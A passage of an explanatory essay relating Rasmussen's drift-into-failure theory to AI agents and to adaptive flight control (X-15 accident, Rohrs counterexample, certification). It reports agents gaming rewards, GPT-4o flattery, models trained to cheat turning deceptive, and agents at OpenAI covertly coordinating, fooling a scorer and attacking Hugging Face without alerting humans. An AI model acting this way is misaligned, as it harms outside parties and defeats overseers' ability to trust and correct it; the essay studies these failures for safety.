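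Cursor itself is the clearest exception. Its Tab model, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

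By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also learned to game its reward by issuing broken tool calls to avoid negative scores and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

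These tricks are mild but worth watching. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Updates at this speed also leave little time to notice a fault. OpenAI needed about three days to be sure that something was wrong with GPT-4o. A company that releases a version every five hours could release fourteen more in that time, each trained on users' responses to an earlier one.

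## Do these changes move toward the boundary of safe operation?

AI agents change as they work, and their refusals often weaken. Rasmussen made the stronger claim that steady pressures push behaviour toward the boundary of safe operation, that small variations help move it there, and that redundant defences hide the movement. Each part of his model has a counterpart in an AI agent, though some match poorly.

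### Pressures, variation and defences

Task reward is the closest match to Rasmussen's gradients. An agent that stores lessons from finished tasks keeps mostly advice on how to finish them, and in the experiments on memory this made every model more willing to carry out harmful requests. User approval has a similar effect. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the model became a flatterer. Both pressures push an agent toward the boundary only where the safe action scores worse, as refusing, pausing to ask, and admitting failure often do. If users gave their highest ratings to agents that stopped and checked, approval would push agents away from the boundary.

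Cost and speed influence these changes mostly through people. A model gains nothing by finishing early unless its training or instructions reward it, but its operators pay for the computing and wait for the results, so they are the ones who shorten the tests or remove a confirmation step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which an automated check replaces most of the user's approvals. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). They chose the mode themselves, so some may have been faster already, but the figure still gives managers a reason to switch.

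For an agent, Rasmussen's "Brownian movements" correspond to sampling noise. The software picks each action at random from the model's probabilities, so the agent may do the same task in different ways. A ferry crew that finds a shortcut remembers it, but an agent without persistent memory starts every task from the same state, so its behaviour varies without drifting. Variations can add up only if something carries them forward, such as a long context, a memory store, a skill library or new weights. Rasmussen's model therefore applies only to some agents, and an engineer can identify them by checking what persists after a task ends.

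The defences are permission prompts, code reviews, automated monitors and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach). They hide movement toward the boundary for the reason Rasmussen gave. If an agent stops double-checking its commands and a reviewer catches the bad ones, the finished work looks the same and arrives sooner.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In Rasmussen's diagram, people move away from the workload boundary because effort is unpleasant. Agents don't tire, and nothing in a model's computation corresponds to that unpleasantness. The nearest equivalent is a limit on how much computing an agent may use before it has to stop.

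Operators can also reset an agent, and thousands of copies may run on the same weights. An update to those weights changes every copy on the same day, whereas crews on different ships drift separately, so they rarely all reach the limit of safe operation at once.

The most important difference is that an agent can change suddenly without any gradual erosion beforehand, as when a summary omits a rule. Organisations sometimes change abruptly too, but *Going Solid*, an analysis of patient safety based on Rasmussen's model, describes a sudden change that followed slow pressure. Hospitals used to have slack that absorbed surges in demand, and modern management removed it as inefficient. Without that slack, a hospital can suddenly become tightly coupled, so that work in one part depends on seemingly insignificant events far away.

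### A random walk with invented numbers

A small model shows how much these differences matter. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real agent. The agent starts at position 0, and the boundary of safe operation is at b = 10. Each task moves the agent toward the boundary by μ = 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5.

In any single task the random part is typically ten times the drift, so an observer would see only noise. After n tasks the drift adds up to 0.05n, and the typical random displacement is 0.5√n. The two are equal at 100 tasks, and after that the drift is larger.

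If the position moves continuously, the chance that the agent has reached the boundary within n tasks is

P(n) = Φ((μn − b) / (σ√n)) + e^(2μb/σ²) × Φ((−μn − b) / (σ√n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term is the chance that the agent is past the boundary at task n. The second adds the cases in which it crossed earlier and wandered back. For 400 tasks,

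P(400) = Φ(1) + e⁴ × Φ(−3) = 0.841 + 54.6 × 0.00135 = 0.915

so the agent has about a 92% chance of crossing. With no drift at all, the same noise gives 32%.

Now suppose the operator resets the agent to 0 every 50 tasks. The chance of crossing within one block of 50 is

P(50) = Φ(−2.12) + e⁴ × Φ(−3.54) = 0.017 + 0.011 = 0.028

and over eight blocks it is 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁸, or about 20%. (With separate tasks in place of continuous movement, both results come out a little lower.) Resets work here because a weak drift needs time. If the drift were 0.5 per task, the average agent would reach the boundary at task 20, and a reset every 50 tasks would achieve almost nothing.

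The conclusion changes if the agent can also cross the boundary in a single jump, for example by losing a rule. Suppose each task carries a 1 in 500 chance of such a jump. Over 400 tasks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 55%. Resetting doesn't lower this chance, because the agent crosses the boundary in the same task as the change. The total risk from jumps and drift is 96% without resets and 64% with them. A supervisor watching for a trend also gets no warning of a jump.

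The walk assumes constant drift. In the memory experiments, attack success rose early and then levelled off, so this assumption may overstate the danger over long periods.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates more of Rasmussen's theory using system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that feed back on one another. Under pressure to improve performance, the boundary of what counts as acceptable drifts, and the simulated organisation ends up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of catastrophic failure. The simulation reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others described in a variety of scenarios. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce the migration, which his diagram alone couldn't establish. A simulation can't show whether real organisations or agents meet those assumptions.

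### Reading drift back from accidents

Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher, gave the idea its best-known name, drift into failure. His paper *Why we need new accident models* uses the example of Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the ocean off California in 2000. A jackscrew and nut moved the horizontal part of the aircraft's tail, and without enough grease the nut's thread wore away. The manufacturer had originally recommended lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours.

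| Year | Flight hours between lubrications |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

Each extension made sense to the people who approved it and was only a small change from the previous norm. Dekker attributes the direction of these changes to an imbalance in feedback. An airline sees at once what it saves by keeping an aircraft in service, but it can't easily see how much safety it has given up. Every flight that lands seems to confirm that the last extension was harmless, and the new interval becomes the starting point for the next extension.

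Critics object that such explanations work backwards from accidents, a weakness that Rasmussen's court cases share. Dekker acknowledges that the deficiencies are easy to find "once the rubble is strewn before one's feet" but were hard for people inside the organisation to recognise. But if nobody could tell at the time, it is fair to ask what distinguishes a drift toward failure from an ordinary revision that turned out badly.

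The intervals in the table, and the direction in which they were changing, were documented before the crash. The intervals did not show how close the aircraft was to the boundary, but mechanics could check this by measuring the play between nut and screw, which shows directly how far the thread has worn, against a limit of 0.040 inches. Nobody required them to record the results, and the manufacturer had no interest in seeing them. The interval between these checks also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. In 1997 the play on the accident aircraft measured exactly 0.040 inches, but another check gave a lower reading and the airline returned the aircraft to service. A plot of these measurements could have supported a warning years before the accident.

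That reply shows that a drift can be visible in advance, but not how often drifts end in accidents. Not every movement is such a drift, either. In *HRO 15c*, a guide to assessing high-reliability organisations, Soule writes that performance fluctuates constantly within safe limits even when nothing goes wrong.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, addresses how to detect drift in software before an accident. Many useful signals are shares of a whole, such as the share of its effort that a team spends on checks. If that share falls from 40% to 30%, the other shares must rise by ten points in total, and a detector that treats the shares as independent can confuse a safe trade-off with accumulating risk. The software's structure also keeps changing, so a fixed list of measurements goes out of date before the rare accident happens.

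Researchers can run the same agent hundreds of times, with and without its memory, and compare the results before anybody gets hurt. They could never do this with airlines, but Zhao and colleagues did it with agents in their memory experiments. The hindsight objection doesn't apply to their results, although these come from test requests, not accidents in use.

### Supervisors who approve more

The people who watch agents also change how they supervise them. An Anthropic study of Claude Code, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that the longer people had used the product, the more often they let it run without approving each action. Anthropic interpreted this gradual shift as "a steady accumulation of trust", but cautioned that the default settings required manual approval, so some users may only have been changing the settings to suit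 their preferences.

More automatic approval does not necessarily mean less supervision. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, the same experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is safe only if they notice it.

Anthropic's later data, however, show that users manually approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* connects this with "approval fatigue", the habit of clicking without paying attention. In a controlled test, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and 13.6% of them stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not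 fall as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, and the testers were not working on their own code, where they might have been more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Even taken at face value, the fall in the testers' catch rate matters less than how low it was at the start. Testers with fresh attention already missed 83% of dangerous commands, and that share rose to 95%, an increase of about one seventh. The testers also added little to the automated check, catching only six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed. When two defences tend to miss the same commands, they protect much less together than their separate catch rates suggest.

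By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most had rules so broad that the agent could run almost any code. This resembles the lubrication intervals more closely than tired clicking does, because each rule stays in force, whereas attention may recover overnight. Each rule also saves time, and usually nothing bad follows. Because the rules are recorded, an organisation could count them each month and track the trend. Switching to auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches back.

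A user's relaxed habits also suit the agent as it was when the user learned to trust it. If the agent has changed since then, the user's habits and the agent's behavior can move toward the boundary of safe operation together, though neither change looks alarming by itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

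Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited that way, which would have made the task impossible for many agents. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

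Several facts suggest that the pressure was there from the start. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. An earlier set of agents had also been exchanging messages in June. OpenAI erased those messages on 6 July while dealing with a security problem, and started new agents the next evening. By the following afternoon, some of the new agents were communicating too, although they had no history to drift from. In terms of the random walk, OpenAI had reset the position to zero, and the agents covered the distance again in less than a day.

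The group's behaviour kept changing after that. In the first hours, most messages were about producing valid solutions together. By 10 July most were about ways to deceive the scorer, and by the afternoon of 11 July roughly 60% were about the attack on Hugging Face. This last step was closer to a sudden jump, set off by other agents' example, than to a gradual drift. Among agents already on the message board, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours after one agent showed that a way in worked. Agents that arrived later joined quickly. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

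Budgets added a pressure that resembles Rasmussen's limits on workload. Agents that had little computing left, or thought their own task was already lost, risked ending their own runs so that others would learn something. The agents also kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

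Rasmussen's main remedy was to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. In this incident many agents saw the boundary. They often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face lay outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it counted as social engineering. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. A visible boundary helps a crew that wants to stay inside it, but the incident suggests this may not be enough for an agent under strong pressure to pass a test.

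The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI assistants do much of the reading. These assistants used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. The investigators say that the assistants made errors and may have judged the agents in the incident too kindly. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

A slower drift could still have happened earlier, during training. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Each training step starts where the last one ended, so a rewarded habit could have grown over many runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced a behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. If training did reinforce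 the message-board habit, erasing the messages could not have removed it, because every new agent started with the same weights.

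## Why did early adaptive flight control become unstable, and what fixed it?

Aircraft designers built automated controllers that change during use decades before anyone built a language-model agent. They needed such controllers because an aircraft's response to tail movement depends on dynamic pressure, the push of the oncoming air, which grows with the air's density and the square of the speed. One degree of tail movement pitches an aircraft sharply at high dynamic pressure and does almost nothing at the edge of space. On the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the U.S. Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

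An autopilot multiplies the error it measures by a number called the gain and moves the control surfaces accordingly. A gain low enough to keep the aircraft from oscillating in thick air is too weak in thin air. According to a lecture by Hovakimyan, a control engineer at the University of Illinois, designers in the early 1950s found that no single gain worked over the range of altitudes and speeds they wanted. One answer was gain scheduling, in which the autopilot looks up its gain in a table. But engineers have to measure the aircraft's aerodynamics to fill in the table, and the autopilot needs reliable air data to use it. A controller that found its own gain would not need those measurements or the air data.

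### A controller that follows a model

In model-reference adaptive control, designers describe the behaviour they want as a small simulated system, the reference model, and run it alongside the real aircraft. The adaptation loop compares the two and adjusts the gain to reduce the difference. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a rule from the late 1950s that engineers call the MIT rule. It is gradient descent on the squared error:

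rate of change of k = −g × e × (slope of e with respect to k)

The controller changed its gain k at a rate proportional to the error e, the slope of e with respect to k, and a constant g that set how fast it adapted. The slope depends on the aircraft, which the controller doesn't know, so engineers had to approximate it. Nothing guaranteed that the adjustments would settle, and with a large g or a large command they could diverge. From the mid-1960s, theorists instead derived the update from a proof of stability.

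A case with one unknown number shows how such a proof works. Let x be the aircraft's departure from level flight, u the control action and r the pilot's command, and let a prime mean a rate of change. The plant, which is the thing under control, the reference model and the controller are

x′ = 2x + u

xm′ = −xm + r

u = −kx + r

Without control, a disturbance in x doubles every 0.35 seconds. With control, x′ = (2 − k)x + r, which matches the reference model when k = 3. The controller doesn't have this value in advance, so it adjusts k using only the measured error e = x − xm, by the rule k′ = gex.

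Subtracting the model from the plant gives e′ = −e − (k − 3)x. Now define

V = e²/2 + (k − 3)²/(2g)

This is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy. If it can't rise, the system can't run away. Its rate of change is

V′ = ee′ + (k − 3)k′/g = −e² − (k − 3)xe + (k − 3)ex = −e²

The theorists chose the update rule so that the last two terms cancel. V therefore never rises, and e and k stay bounded. The total of e² over all time also can't exceed the starting value of V. If the command is bounded, e must shrink to zero, because an error that kept returning at the same size would eventually push that total past any limit.

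However, k need not reach 3, because V stops falling once e is zero. Suppose the command is zero, so xm stays at zero and e = x. Then (k − 2)² + gx² stays constant. With g = 1, starting at x = 1 and k = 0 leaves k at 4.24, while starting at x = 0.1 and k = 2 leaves k at 2.1. In both cases x goes to zero, but a controller left with k = 2.1 will start to correct the next disturbance at a tenth of the intended speed.

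### What sensor noise does to the gain

Real sensors add noise n, so the controller sees x + n. The update rule becomes

k′ = g(e + n)(x + n) = g(ex + en + xn + n²)

If the noise is fast and averages to zero, the two terms with a single n roughly average out. The n² term doesn't, because a square is never negative. With a zero command, the whole update is g(x + n)², so k can rise but never fall, which engineers call parameter drift.

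Suppose g = 1 and the noise has a typical size of 0.1, so its square averages 0.01. The gain k starts at its ideal value of 3, rises by 0.01 per second, and reaches 21 after half an hour. The climb slows once the gain is high enough for feedback to cancel some of the noise, but it never stops. Nobody watching the aircraft would notice, because in these equations a higher gain only makes x settle faster.

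### The loss of the third X-15

Only one of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It had reference models for pitch and roll, but adjusted its gains by a cruder rule, described in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). The controller raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating. A filter isolated the frequency at which an oscillation would appear, and a circuit compared the amplitude at that frequency with a preset level. The gain went down if the amplitude was above that level and up otherwise.

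This worked well for 64 flights. In the ground simulator, the system gave acceptable handling even when engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that a pilot couldn't fly the aircraft unaided. In thin air and during re-entry, pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s. Elsewhere, they rated the systems about the same.

The weakness was that things other than instability could change the measured amplitude. Thompson and Welsh describe two ways this happened in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a NASA paper written after the accident. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and stick movements all contained some of the monitored frequency, so they lowered the gain when nothing was wrong. A large, slow signal could instead saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation, which let the gain rise past the point of stability.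 This saturation had already made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to 266,000 feet. The times below count from its release from a B-52 and come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Minutes and seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1:00 | Arcing in an experiment on the wingtip disturbs the electrical system |
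| 1:33–1:53 | Adams rocks the wings as planned but too far, and a slow yaw to the right begins |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

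The adaptive system contributed twice, the first time because its gain was too low. Where the air was too thin for the tail to work, the X-15 steered with small rockets, which the MH-96 switched on when its average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. Electrical noise kept lowering the gain, so the automatic rockets were off for most of the arc above the atmosphere. The cockpit had no indicator for this. Each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on by chance, and the aircraft responded normally. At 3:18 the flight controller told him he was "a little bit high" but in "real good shape".

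After Adams took manual control of the rockets, he apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft further off course until it was flying sideways. During the spin, the aircraft turned faster than 20 degrees per second, which caused a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope to switch off the yaw damping.

The second time, the gain was too high. Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the oscillation signal, so during the spin all the gains rose to their maximum. When the aircraft came out of the spin and fell into thicker air, the gain should have dropped, but it stayed high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, as fast as they could move. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both, and the resulting forces tore the aircraft apart.

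Barshi and colleagues blame the oscillation for the break-up. They think Adams would probably have prevented it had he disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. But the first cause on their list is that managers hadn't required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment, and the list also includes ground controllers' failure to abort the flight when they saw signs of trouble. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the MH-96 worked as designed, and that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) say this is the only accident to have killed a crew member of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

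### Would a modern design have saved it?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modeling the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, and went into a spin and an oscillation, as the real one had. A controller with a modern stability proof recovered from the same fault. Dydek and colleagues concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. In 2010 they revisited the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, using a controller whose stability proof covers both gain scheduling and limits on how far the surfaces can move.

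That conclusion depends on the fault they assumed, a sudden loss of control-surface effectiveness, which is one of the faults the new controller was built to handle. They worked from the radio transcript because, they said, no recorded flight data were available. But Thompson and Welsh had plotted the gains from the last flight, and in their account the noise pushed the gains down and disabled the rockets while the surfaces still worked. The surfaces also reached a limit on how fast they could move, which a proof about how far they can move doesn't cover. The simulation shows that a controller backed by a proof can survive a fault that defeats the MH-96, but not what would have happened to Adams, who also had a misleading display and no warning about his rockets.

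### The Rohrs counterexample

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the equations describing the controlled system had the right form and that only some of their numbers were unknown. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens when the system has dynamics that the equations leave out.

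Their simulated plant responded to the control action through a small hidden lag:

x′ = −x + 2v

v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

The designer's equations assume that the controller's signal, u, acts on the plant immediately. The plant actually receives a signal v that follows u about an eighth of a second late, a difference that is hard to see in slow manoeuvres. The reference model, which defines the desired response to a command r, was xm′ = −3xm + 3r. Without the lag, the controller would match this model exactly with a gain of 1 on the plant's output and 1.5 on the command. With the lag, the loop becomes unstable once the output gain exceeds 17.

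Rohrs and colleagues showed that two kinds of signal can push the gain there. One is a command that oscillates at certain frequencies, such as 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second), where the lag exactly inverts the plant's output relative to its input, so a correction meant to reduce the error enlarges it. The other is a disturbance in the measured output at any frequency, even a constant offset. They traced both to what they called infinite-gain operators, parts of the adaptation loop that can turn a bounded input into an unbounded output. The squared noise in the earlier example behaves this way.

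With the same lag added to that example, the plant x′ = 2x + v becomes unstable when the gain k exceeds 22.7. Noise raises k by 0.01 per second, so k climbs from 3 to 22.7 in about 33 minutes, and the drift barely shows in the aircraft's motion during that time. Once k passes 22.7, x oscillates, the growing x² raises k faster, and k never comes back down.

Output disturbances are harder to dismiss than the oscillating command, because every sensor has some. The command is arguably artificial, since it is much faster than the reference model can follow and a careful designer would filter it out. The 1985 version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues begins with an editor's note that the paper had stirred discussion among adaptive control researchers for years, and ends with a commentary by Åström. In his thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Rohrs extended the analysis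 to self-tuning and other designs, in both continuous and discrete time.

### Repairs to the update rule

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the measured error is below a set threshold. If the noise in the example never exceeds 0.15, a threshold of 0.15 stops noise alone from moving the gain. But the controller no longer adapts to correct real errors below the threshold, and the designer has to know how large the noise can get, because the drift returns if the noise peaks at 0.2 in a storm.

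Leakage, also called sigma modification, adds a term that pulls the gain back toward zero:

k′ = gex − σk

With σ = 0.01, the leak lowers k by 0.1 per second when k = 10, ten times as fast as the noise raises it. But the leak also erases what the controller has learned. Suppose the command is zero, there is no noise and the aircraft starts at x = 1 with k = 0. Within a few seconds k climbs to about 4.2 and x nearly vanishes. The leak then lowers k, and after about 75 seconds k falls below 2 and the aircraft is unstable again, but x is by now too small for its growth to be noticeable. About three minutes after the start, x jumps to about 1.2, more than its starting value. This burst drives k up again, and the cycle repeats with smaller bursts until x settles near 0.14 instead of zero.

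Engineers call this bursting. It can also occur without leakage, when an adaptive controller runs for a long time with little happening. The measurements then contain almost no information about the plant, so noise moves the controller's estimates until the loop becomes unstable. The oscillation that follows contains plenty of information, which may bring the estimates back. (Noise in the leakage example would keep x from becoming so tiny, and the bursts would come sooner and be smaller.)

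Nguyen, of NASA's Ames Research Center, tested a different correction term on the Rohrs plant. As adaptation becomes very fast, his controller behaves like a linear system, which engineers can check with ordinary methods. The maximum strength of the correction depends on the kind of uncertainty, so the designer still has to know something about what the model leaves out.

Projection keeps the gain inside a range fixed in advance. If the range in the example runs from 2.5 to 10, drift stops at 10, well short of 22.7. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves that a smooth form of projection keeps the system stable despite hidden dynamics, whatever state the plant starts in. The proof covers linear plants that don't change over time and whose states can all be measured.

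With projection, the controller can't adapt to anything that needs a gain outside the range. If damage changed the plant to x′ = 12x + u, the right gain would be 13, and with a cap of 10 the aircraft would be lost. Projection also helps only if every gain in the range is safe. The MH-96 had a maximum gain, and its oscillation began while the gain was at that maximum.

Another approach is to keep the command varied enough that the right gain can be identified from the measurements, a condition called persistent excitation. In the example, a constant command of 1 is enough, because the error can then be zero only if k = 3. With the same noise, k settles at 3.01. A command of 0.1 is too weak, and k drifts upward as before. The command has to be at least twice the typical size of the noise, and if there are more unknown numbers, it has to contain more frequencies.

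Persistent excitation requires moving the aircraft in ways the flight itself doesn't call for. In NASA's Learn-to-Fly tests, small remotely flown aircraft added test movements to their controls so that the software could estimate their aerodynamics in flight. On a flight described in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021), engineers deliberately degraded the aircraft's roll stability. The aircraft followed its commands poorly and oscillated at first, then improved as the software updated its control laws. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* calls balancing learning about a system with controlling it the grand goal of the field, because too much of either harms the other.

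### The dispute over L1 control

Fast adaptation removes errors quickly but can excite dynamics that the controller's model leaves out. L1 control, which Hovakimyan helped to develop, is meant to adapt fast without exciting them. The controller estimates the unknown part of the aircraft's behavior as fast as its computer allows, then passes the resulting command through a filter that removes fast changes. According to L1 theory, the filter determines how much unmodeled lag the system can tolerate, and faster estimation doesn't reduce that tolerance. However, the controller can't cancel disturbances that change faster than the filter allows.

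Critics argue that very fast adaptation leaves nothing that deserves the name. In the example, rewrite the plant as x′ = −x + u + 3x, where the controller knows everything except the last term. If estimation is instantaneous, the estimate always equals x′ + x − u. Put it through a simple filter of speed ω, and the algebra reduces to

u = ω × (integral of r − x over time) − ωx

This is a proportional-integral controller, one of the oldest designs in engineering, with fixed gains. With the hidden lag, it is stable for ω between about 2.4 and 18.8. An engineer could have chosen ω directly. Critics also point out that very fast updates can cause numerical errors.

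Supporters can reply that real estimators run at finite speed and that aircraft dynamics are nonlinear and change over time. In flight tests on a small unmanned aircraft, an L1 controller stayed stable when engineers injected artificial dynamics modelled on the Rohrs problem. That is good evidence of robustness, but critics ask whether a fixed controller would have done equally well. The algebra above answers that question only for a simple plant with an infinitely fast estimator.

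### What carries over to a language-model agent

The stability proof assumed that the equation for the plant was known except for one number, that u pushes x in a known direction, and that some value of k gives the wanted behaviour. An agent that manages an inbox or a codebase has no such equation. Nobody knows whether any set of stored notes would make it behave as intended on every task, and a note added for safety can also make it refuse harmless work. Researchers still dispute what rule a language model uses to learn from its context, so they can't choose that rule to make two terms cancel.

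AI agents have a partial counterpart to the controller's measurable error. A coding agent gets test results and a chat model gets ratings, but both can be wrong in ways that don't average out. Sensor noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, whereas the user ratings in GPT-4o's training favoured flattery. Even unbiased noise caused drift in the example, and a biased signal is worse because neither a stronger command nor more data removes the bias.

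Operators could keep a saved copy of the tested agent as a reference model, give both versions the same request and compare the results. This shows whether the agent has changed, and much of what the earlier experiments on memory did was the same comparison. But the difference between two replies isn't a signed number like e, so operators can't tell from it which note to change or by how much.

Persistent excitation, or sufficiently varied input, has the closest counterpart in AI agents. With a zero command, the adaptive controller could end at either 2.1 or 4.24 with no error. Similarly, an agent with a record of only harmless work might or might not still refuse a harmful request. Adding refusals to that record, as in the memory experiments, supplies some of the missing variety.

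Bounds are harder to transfer to AI agents. When a controller has a single gain limited to between 2.5 and 10, an engineer can check the whole range. Developers can cap the size of an agent's memory store or limit how far fine-tuning moves its weights, but a cap on the length of its notes doesn't ensure that it will act safely, because one short sentence can be enough to make the agent skip a confirmation step.

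## Can a controller that learns in flight be certified?

An aviation authority has to accept an airliner's flight software before the plane can carry passengers, and a proof that the control equations are stable is only part of the evidence. No controller that learns in flight appears to have been certified for civil use. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, wrote that the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified none. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, found adaptive systems in industrial plants and missile guidance but not in civil aviation. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, still listed certification gaps among the open problems. In 2024 the FAA called learning in operation a research topic.

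### What DO-178C asks for

Authorities judge airborne software mainly by the document DO-178C. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, issued it in December 2011, according to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*. It replaced DO-178B, which Jacklin and much of the older literature discuss.

Developers first write down what the software must do, then break this into more detailed requirements. They link every requirement to the code that implements it, so that a reviewer can see why each piece of code exists. They write tests from the requirements, stating the expected results in advance, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. They also record which version they tested and control every change to it. How strictly these steps apply depends on the harm a failure could do, rated on five levels from catastrophic to no safety effect.

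Suppose the software must sound a warning when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning), and high with the gear up (no warning).

Suppose a developer submits the adaptive controller from the last section, u = −kx with k′ = gex. Its code has no branches, so one test run executes every line and gives complete coverage. But that run tests only a few values of the gain k, and with the hidden lag the aircraft becomes unstable whenever k exceeds 22.7. The tester also can't state the expected output in advance, because it depends on k, which depends on everything that has happened since take-off. For x = 1, the correct output is −3 if k is 3 and −10 if k is 10.

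Wilkinson and colleagues, who worked at Honeywell and NASA, make the same two points about adaptive systems in general. A learned parameter can take infinitely many values even within a limited range, so nobody can test them all. They also say the learned state is unobservable and therefore unknown. That seems too strong for a controller with one gain, k, because an engineer can record k during a test. It is harder to list all the flights that could lead to each value of k.

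Jacklin went through 25 items that DO-178B asks developers to provide and judged six of them harder for adaptive software:

- the performance requirements
- the software requirements, including those derived from others
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the overall plan for certification
- the life-cycle data

His list does not include configuration management or traceability. The adaptive controller's code is the same after a thousand flights, so the version record stays accurate even though the aircraft may respond differently. DO-178B in effect treats the controller as one fixed function with internal states.

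Some developers have argued that ordinary methods can satisfy every item. Jacklin agreed that a developer could produce all the documents, but objected that DO-178B contains no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and the engineers it designates decide that, and they had no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to compare with, which makes a first approval harder to get.

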